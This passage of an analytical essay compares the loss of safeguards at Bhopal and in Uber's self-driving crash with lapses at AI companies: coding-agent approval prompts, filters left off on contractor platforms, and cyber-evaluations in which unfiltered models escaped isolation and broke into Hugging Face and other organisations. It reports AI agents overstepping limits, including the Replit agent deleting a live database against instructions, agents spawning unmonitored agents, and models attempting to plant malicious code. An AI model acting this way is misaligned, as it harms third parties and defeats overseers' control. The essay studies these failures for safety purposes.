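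The car also used to carry two employees, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after fitting a tablet that made the recording simpler. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

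The table combines the car's records with a simulation that Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down, and keeps looking down for five seconds |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label keeps changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 2.5 | *Volvo's warning would have sounded* |
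| 1.4 | *Volvo's emergency braking would have started* |
| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises an emergency and begins the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber's system had tracked her for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time the system changed how it classified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

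In Volvo's simulation, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

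The one-second delay probably mattered less than the loss of Volvo's braking. Uber also limited how abruptly its system could start braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within that limit, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, which might have made Herzberg's injuries less severe.

All of this left the driver as the main protection in an emergency. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also treated the distraction as a predictable effect of automation. People get worse at watching a machine as it fails less often. Vasquez had completed that route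 73 times in self-driving mode.

A camera filmed the driver, but Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the ten months to February 2018. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations, whose department ran the tests, was also the safety manager. Each change had a plausible explanation, but Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing their combined effect.

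Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it had moved its radars to other frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay in stages, without any increase in false alarms. Each car again carried two people, a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Uber had set up a safety department independent of the development team. The new tests were much less demanding, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Still, the technical problems that had justified switching off Volvo's braking were, like the leaking pumps at Bhopal, real but fixable, and Uber had solved them within nine months.

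Uber announced in 2020 that it was selling its self-driving unit. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

### Approving everything

The user of a coding agent has a job rather like that of Uber's driver. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked permission before changing a file or running a command. Users could skip every request by starting it with a setting that Anthropic had named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

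Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the agent's approval requests turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed some of these commands automatically. Many rules were so broad that they allowed nearly any command, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

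Users who did get the requests approved 97% of them. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They evidently read the plans, which come up rarely and concern what they want done.

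Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. People working on their own code have more to lose than the testers did, so they may refuse more often, but this difference is less likely to explain the decline within a session.

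According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company responded in March 2026 with a preview of auto mode, in which a software filter reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Companies on its enterprise plan still had to opt in, and their administrators can turn it off for everyone.

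The filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands it missed (six of 116), compared with 13.6% overall, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Adding an inattentive person to the filter would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic deliberately removed this safeguard, with a compensating measure and a review. Outside firms attacked the new filter, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, since business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions. Its evidence from real use is weaker than its evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety software had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in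 auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could account for some of that gap.

Auto mode is also worse than a careful person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, the filter missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

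### Is this normalisation of deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the industry is repeating the mistake that led to the Challenger accident. He argues that language models are unreliable by nature, so an independent control should check anything they produce before it has consequences. Companies increasingly let agents act without such a control, and because usually nothing goes wrong, a shortcut meant to be temporary becomes the normal way to work.

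Rehberger is most concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. An agent can work properly for months before it reads such a page, but that record is little evidence of how it will respond, because nobody was attacking it before. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, doubts that anyone will care until an attack of this kind causes serious economic harm that makes the news.

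Agents also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin later recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. Only a written instruction to the agent had protected the database, and relying on one is the sort of trust that Rehberger warns against. Nobody had skipped a permission request. Anthropic's internal incident log has milder examples, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code because it had misread an instruction.

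The obvious reply to Rehberger is that the requests protected very little. If people refuse one dangerous command in seven, and one in 20 when they are tired, turning the requests off removes much less protection than it appears to. Requiring them could even make things worse by driving users to the setting that has no checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving toward using no checks.

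This reply is an argument against the requests, but it does not answer Rehberger's main point. He wants a control that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, and a request that people approve without reading does not provide that. Auto mode provides it only partly because its filter is also a language model, although its designers hide the agent's explanations from the filter so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A sandbox, a sealed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, fits his argument better. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because somebody has to reconfigure it for each new capability.

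Vaughan's term, normalisation of deviance, fits the users who turned all the safeguards off without replacing them. They departed from a known standard by using an option whose name warned of the danger, and more of them loosened the rules each month while most came to no harm. The term fits Anthropic's change of default less well, because Anthropic measured the old safeguard before replacing it. Normalisation could still set in later if a long run without accidents persuades people to rely on auto mode for live systems, which Anthropic advises against.

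### Filters as a customer setting

Businesses that rent a model through a cloud provider can often weaken its filters without breaking any rule. The three largest providers handled this quite differently in 2025, according to their documentation.

By default, Microsoft's Azure service blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or above. Customers could make the filters stricter or looser, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off or have them only label content. Microsoft could also keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless it approved a customer's opting out. The adjustable filters on Google's newer Gemini models were off by default, although some protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, always ran. Amazon's Bedrock service sold its configurable filters as a separate feature that customers had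 to set up and attach to a model, and it logged requests and answers for customers only if they asked. All three companies may have changed these settings since.

Microsoft's arrangement is the closest to management of change, because someone outside the customer's business must approve turning the filter off. With the other two, customers who never opened the settings had fewer filters than those who did. No one at a company that left the settings alone decided to turn a safeguard down, and the company may have no record that anyone considered it. The model's trained refusals remain in all these cases, so it still has some protection when a filter is missing.

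Some companies even remove the refusals from the models they sell. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes an American start-up that sells an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model. The company says its customers need the model for security testing that other models refuse to do. The company keeps a few limits, including one on text about child sexual abuse. No federal rule required it to include any particular safeguard or to ask anyone's permission. A customer who buys such a model chooses to do without a safeguard that somebody else built, a choice with no real equivalent at Bhopal.

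### Looser limits on a consumer chatbot

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would become less restrictive. He said the company had made it cautious because of concerns about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He also said new tools now allowed the company to relax most of the restrictions safely. OpenAI disclosed the decision and the reason for it, but outsiders had to rely on its claim that the tools were good enough.

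The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide in 2024 and 2025 to keep people using the product. They say the company did this so that the model would continue conversations where it had previously refused. Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

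Some of this is not in dispute. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's published rules told its models to stay in such a conversation and encourage the person to get help. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's motive for the change and the change's part in the death are allegations. It isn't clear that the new rule was a weaker safeguard, because a flat refusal can also harm somebody in distress. But a rule that keeps people talking depends more on how the model behaves late in a conversation, when OpenAI says its safeguards could be less reliable.

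### The Pentagon's demand

In the cases so far, a company or its users wanted a safeguard removed. In 2026 a government customer demanded it, and the developer refused. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence department and barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

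These limits are safeguards in the form of usage rules rather than software such as a filter. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the restrictions could endanger military operations.

After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain in March 2026, under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract.

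The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with the wider bans, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. The department could not, however, punish Anthropic outside the contract for refusing its terms.

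A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

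Katsas's argument is serious, because a safeguard that acts at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Uber's engineers had the same worry about sudden braking. But the argument applies better to some safeguards than to others. A filter or a trained refusal could stop a model in the middle of an operation, whereas a customer whose contract rules out two uses knows beforehand not to plan for them and can buy something else for those purposes.

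On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive since 2018. Anthropic has kept its two limits so far. But if the designation stands, other developers will know that they can lose far more than the contract in question by refusing to drop a limit.

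## Are safeguards left off in testing, contractor work and other special channels?

AI developers and testers have left safeguards off in several channels that they did not regard as ordinary use, in one case for eleven months. The Pentagon and the users of coding agents knew which limits they wanted removed, but some of the people responsible for these channels didn't know that a safeguard was off. Others knew but thought this was harmless in that setting, much as staff at Bhopal put the scrubber on standby because production had stopped.

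### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, from May 2025, when the company released its first models with the filters, until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors hired through outside vendors talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers.

Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access during those months and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

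The software flag that switched off the filters and logging was meant for internal use, and may have been reasonable for employees Anthropic had vetted itself. But vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors' checks could not have kept out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It says such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026. A job in red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) would have been enough to use the model without the filters or logging.

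The Next Web does not report what led Anthropic to discover the gap. With no logs to search, the company had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human participants had written and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
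- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon, but it is weakest for red-teaming, where contractors ask for dangerous things as part of the job and a real attempt would look like ordinary work. Even if none of the 30 sampled transcripts was a real attempt, as many as about 35 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 to detect harmful content.

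The flag could not have removed the models' trained refusals, so some protection remained, although contractors who rate unfinished models may encounter some whose training is incomplete. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably need help over a long period.

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated the risk as very low. Anthropic has since corrected that rating to low. It also now thinks it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about, and says it disclosed this one partly so that other developers would check for the same problem.

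### Other gaps inside the company

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks.

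In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes another case, in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents, which ran without permission requests or monitoring because of old instructions. Staff found out because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such computers.

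If someone said they had got past Anthropic's filters, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had gone around the filters rather than defeated them. The contractor case supports this. Attackers who tested Anthropic's newer filter very rarely found a serious weakness, but the contractors could reach a model that had no filter.

### Three security tests that reached real systems

Nobody had decided to leave the filters off in the contractor case, but security testers do so deliberately. They want to measure how well a model can break into computers, and a filter that blocks hacking would prevent that. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that models they were testing this way had acted against real people or companies.

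OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says it left out the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking in order to estimate the models' maximum ability. The models also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The company relied instead on an isolated test environment without direct internet access.

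That isolation failed, and the models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger earlier. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, security staff found that the models had taken over an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

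According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier activity was. This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The nature of the test may have made this worse, because staff expect suspicious network activity from a model they have told to hack something. OpenAI admits in its technical report that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

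Outside critics think protections were missing beyond the test itself. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports a dispute over OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, which calls for protections against misbehaviour when the company makes heavy internal use of a model with a high hacking risk. In February, OpenAI had argued that an earlier model did not need them because it had not been shown to work independently for long periods. The models in the July incident reportedly worked alone for days, so the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI told Nolan it was still reviewing the incident. The policy's wording is open to interpretation, but OpenAI's February argument is a weak defence for models that could work alone for that long.

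OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

The models still had their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environment had live internet access, although Anthropic had told the models it had none. The most serious known harm was access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another incident, malicious code ran on 15 outside systems, and a security company's credentials were stolen.

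The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, later complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were incidents beyond these three. The anonymous site 0dev reports that Anthropic found a fourth while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. If so, a search designed to find such incidents had missed it.

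That spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and tightened the isolated environments where it ran its own work. But it acknowledges that this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access. They wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources a capable human attacker would have.

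In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm. The most serious attempt was to add malicious code to a public software project, and it failed because a person reviewing the code rejected it. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

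AISI explains that its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original judgement may well have been right, but the test arrangements stayed the same as the models changed, much as the alarm setting at Bhopal stayed the same after the tank warmed up.

### Election answers on the developer interface

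Another special channel is the developer interface, or API, which programmers use to send requests to a model from their own software. NPR (November 2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on tests of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's.

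Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface, where those safeguards should have been active. If the nonprofit is right, the election safeguards were either missing there too or did little to prevent the errors.

Even if Anthropic is right, its explanation is only partly reassuring. Other companies build products on the developer interface, and people who ask those products how to vote may not know that the model's own website has safeguards the products may lack. The companies can add safeguards themselves, but only if they know which ones are missing.

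### Why did these channels seem safe?

| Case | Decision or oversight? | Why it seemed safe | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms | Oversight | The flag treated the traffic as internal | 11 months | Anthropic | None found |
| OpenAI's test | Decision | The test environment was isolated | From the start of the break-in, 5 days at most for Hugging Face and 8 for OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face |
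| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Decision to remove filters; oversight on internet access | Anthropic thought the environment was sealed | About 3 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Break-ins at three organisations |
| AISI's test | Decision | The risk had been acceptable with earlier models | 3 days | AISI's security team | None found |
| Claude's election answers | Not established | Not established | Not established | Outside testers | Wrong answers; effect on voters unknown |

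The two cases that involved an oversight went unnoticed for months, and the two that were entirely deliberate went unnoticed for days. This may be because people who know a safeguard is off can watch for trouble, while people who believe it is on have no reason to. But four cases are too few to establish this, and some problems may also have been easier to detect. OpenAI's and AISI's models set off security alerts, whereas the missing filters on the contractor platforms caused no visible disturbance, and the flag that disabled them had also disabled the logging.

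There is no sign that anyone left these safeguards off to save money. The testers thought filters would spoil their measurements, and the contractor gap came from a flag that did more than its makers intended. The cases are therefore poor evidence about cost-cutting, but better evidence that people judge a hazard by what the activity is called. Anthropic writes that test ranges containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because "nothing inside them is real". However, these ranges run a real model, and any internet connection they have is also real.

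A security test can in fact be more dangerous than ordinary use. Testers tell the model to attack something, remove the filters that would stop it, and give it a difficult task that rewards persistence. They also repeat the test many times. Anthropic's six bad runs in 141,006 work out at about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such event would be:

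| Number of runs | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 141,006 | 99.8% |

The runs were not really independent, since four of the six involved the same scenario and organisation. But the calculation shows how a team could run hundreds of tests without trouble and conclude that its arrangements were safe, when it had run too few to see a failure. The risk also depends heavily on the model and the setup. AISI's rate was ten in 122 runs, or about 8%.

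Not every special channel gets less care. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic checked the recent internal tests it had run in its own isolated environments and found various faulty settings, but no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources.

### When is it sound to test without safeguards?

A developer has good reason to test a model without its filters. With the filters on, a low score could mean that the model cannot do something dangerous or that the filters stopped it. The developer needs to know which, because the model's ability determines how strong its safeguards must be at release. Some people will also reach the unfiltered model by defeating the filters, stealing the model or, as on the contractor platforms, finding a route that the filters do not cover.

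This argument justifies removing safeguards that would change the result, such as blocking filters and sometimes trained refusals, but not monitoring, because software that only observes a test does not lower the model's score. Even software that can stop a run need not affect the measurement if it acts only when the model leaves the permitted targets. Yet Anthropic's models ran without filters or the usual monitoring, and OpenAI's ran without automatic review.

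Those safeguards would probably have helped. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests, and OpenAI concludes that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Both companies have an interest in saying that their products are safer than their test setups. Even so, the case for these safeguards is stronger than the case for the idle scrubber at Bhopal, which was too small for the release.

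Training did not make up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic's models still had their training, yet Anthropic later called their actions misaligned, meaning that they went against how it wants its models to behave. It considered the misalignment narrow in scope because the models were still trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic allows testing without filters only if the test is "appropriately contained".

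In August 2026 Anthropic set out what this requires and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to it:

- **Isolation.** The test runs in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and staff verify this before every evaluation. Any exception needs a reliable way to detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope.
- **A trial attack.** Before the real test, the model itself looks for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
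- **A solvable task.** Staff confirm that the model can complete the exercise by permitted means. OpenAI and AISI both found that tasks which were impossible, or seemed so to the model, had contributed to their incidents.
- **Clear limits.** The instructions tell the model what it must not do. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which was false, when it could have told them not to use the internet.
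- **Live monitoring.** Software watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model goes out of scope, and ends the run.

The three incidents show why testers need more than one of these measures. Checking the network connection would have caught the mistake in Irregular's environment, but it would not have revealed the previously unknown software flaw that defeated OpenAI's isolation. At AISI, the check would have found an open connection, which the testers intended. Live monitoring could have shortened all three incidents, and it does not depend on predicting how the isolation will fail.

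Monitoring also requires someone willing to stop the test. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but staff let the run continue. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a filter for its internal tests that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

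## Where does the comparison with a chemical plant break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly in how safeguards fail and are restored. An operator can switch an AI filter off or back on in seconds, whereas Bhopal's flare needed a new length of pipe before it could work again. The pressures that lead managers to neglect safeguards are more alike, and people who argue from industrial disasters to AI rely mostly on these similarities.

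### From past disasters to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and weakened independent oversight. Oversight weakens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. For instance, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

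The argument assumes that ordinary organisations can produce such disasters without villains or broken rules, and that AI companies work under the same conditions. If both are true, a company could complete every safety test it has promised and still drift towards an accident.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. AI developers plainly compete hard, and they write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. But for structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products ahead of safety. They may be right, but they are not a representative sample of staff.

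Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", because a company that was learning under difficult conditions might also lose researchers and revise its policies. They also accept that AI developers know much more about this kind of drift than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they doubt that this knowledge is enough.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, start from the principle that safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers and budgets, not of any single part. They list six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned. Organisations misjudge risk, reward growth over caution, always rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame the operator when the system fails.

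Kroll and colleagues cite Meta's chief operating officer, who named her conference room "Only Good News", and a former employee's testimony that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Many of their examples concern social media or older prediction software, and the examples don't measure how often AI companies lose safeguards. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether established methods of hazard analysis will work for AI.

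Kroll and colleagues do describe one case in which software companies have kept their discipline. Large internet companies give each service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure, and engineers can hold back new features once the service has used it up. Executives can overrule them, but the companies' cultures deliberately make this difficult. The arrangement works partly because an outage immediately costs the company money. A missing safety filter mostly harms other people, so managers have less reason to keep to a limit. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulation or another outside force has to impose it.

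None of this work examines Bhopal closely. Kroll and colleagues name it only in their abstract, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) briefly mentions it as a disaster that better safeguards could have helped prevent. This is only partly true, because the main safeguards could not have kept the water out of the tank.

### Switching off, wearing out and keeping records

Software has few physical limits, so people keep adding to it until nobody fully understands it. Dobbe calls this the "curse of flexibility," a phrase borrowed from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Safeguards are more likely to be lost in software than in a plant. Taking a flare out of service means removing a pipe, which leaves a visible gap, while someone may be able to turn off a filter by changing one line of a settings file, possibly by accident.

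It should also make them less harmful, because the operator can restore a filter everywhere at once. But somebody has to notice the problem first. Anthropic's contractor platforms went without filters for eleven months, so the speed of the repair hardly mattered. Fast changes can also do damage. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to a popular security program that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers. And developers can't restore a filter on a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded.

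A filter's code does not wear out, but the models, attacks and access routes around it change. The 737 MAX shows how software can become dangerous even so. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that one of the aircraft's systems had already worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down when a sensor failed.

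A company that moves an old filter to a new model takes a similar risk. Engineers can measure how thin a corroded pipe has become, but an outdated filter looks the same as it did when it worked. Methyl isocyanate was no more reactive in 1984 than in 1980, while AI models become more capable every few months, so losing a safeguard becomes both more likely and more harmful.

The clearest advantage AI operators have is that they can log every request. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the July attack, which turned out to come from OpenAI's test models. With help from AI agents, its staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack in hours, rather than the days it would usually have taken. People still disagree about how the water got into the tank at Bhopal.

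Good logs make a lost safeguard easier to find and should limit the harm. But somebody can also turn logging off, as happened on the contractor platforms. Logs may also leave out the reasons for a change. Kroll and colleagues point out that programming tools automatically keep a history of every edit, while teams record the decisions behind them haphazardly, if at all. An investigator might learn who loosened a filter and when, but not whether anyone had judged the change safe.

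Another difference is that a model may still refuse a dangerous request when its filter is off. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a filter's refusals separately from those of the model behind it. They put two filters in turn in front of the same small model and sent 100 harmful requests through each. With the first filter, all 100 requests were refused, 99 of them by the filter. With the second, the model refused 91 and the filter refused none, because the requests arrived in a form the filter could not read.

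An operator who counted only refusals would have thought the second filter worked almost as well as the first. The difference was obvious with another model, which seldom refused such requests by itself. That model gave harmful answers to 60% of them with no filter, about 60% with filters that could not read them, and 2% with a filter that could. Trained refusals therefore reduce the harm from losing a filter, by an amount that depends on the model, but they also make the loss harder to notice.

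### Attackers, scale and small harms

Union Carbide argued that no safety system can withstand a deliberate attack. An AI operator can't use that excuse, because many filters are meant to stop deliberate misuse.

The usual calculations for layers of protection also assume that failures occur by chance, so they understate the danger when people are searching for a gap. Suppose a filter misses one in every thousand ways of phrasing a request. Ordinary users will rarely come across a phrasing it misses, but someone who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding one, and can then reuse it and tell others. Searching can also get a gap closed sooner if the person who finds it reports it, as an outsider did with the key that Anthropic's contractors had obtained.

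The number of people who depend on a safeguard also differs. A chemical plant endangers its neighbours, while one developer's setting can affect millions of users around the world. Thousands of deployers also choose their own settings. Suppose 2,000 companies of equal size use a model, and each filter is off 1% of the time. If each company runs its own filter, about 20 companies will be unprotected at any moment. If they all rely on the developer's filter, all 2,000 will be unprotected at once 1% of the time and protected the rest of the time.

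The average exposure is the same whether filters are separate or shared. With separate filters, somebody is almost certain to be unprotected, but each loss is small. A shared filter fails less often, but when it does, the harm is closer in scale to Bhopal's. Kroll and colleagues add that developers often push responsibility onto deployers and their staff, who may lack the information they need to manage the risk.

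AI harms are also often spread over many small events. Kroll and colleagues describe an American system that chose patients for extra medical care using past costs as a measure of illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the system underestimated their needs. The total harm was serious, but there was no single accident to investigate.

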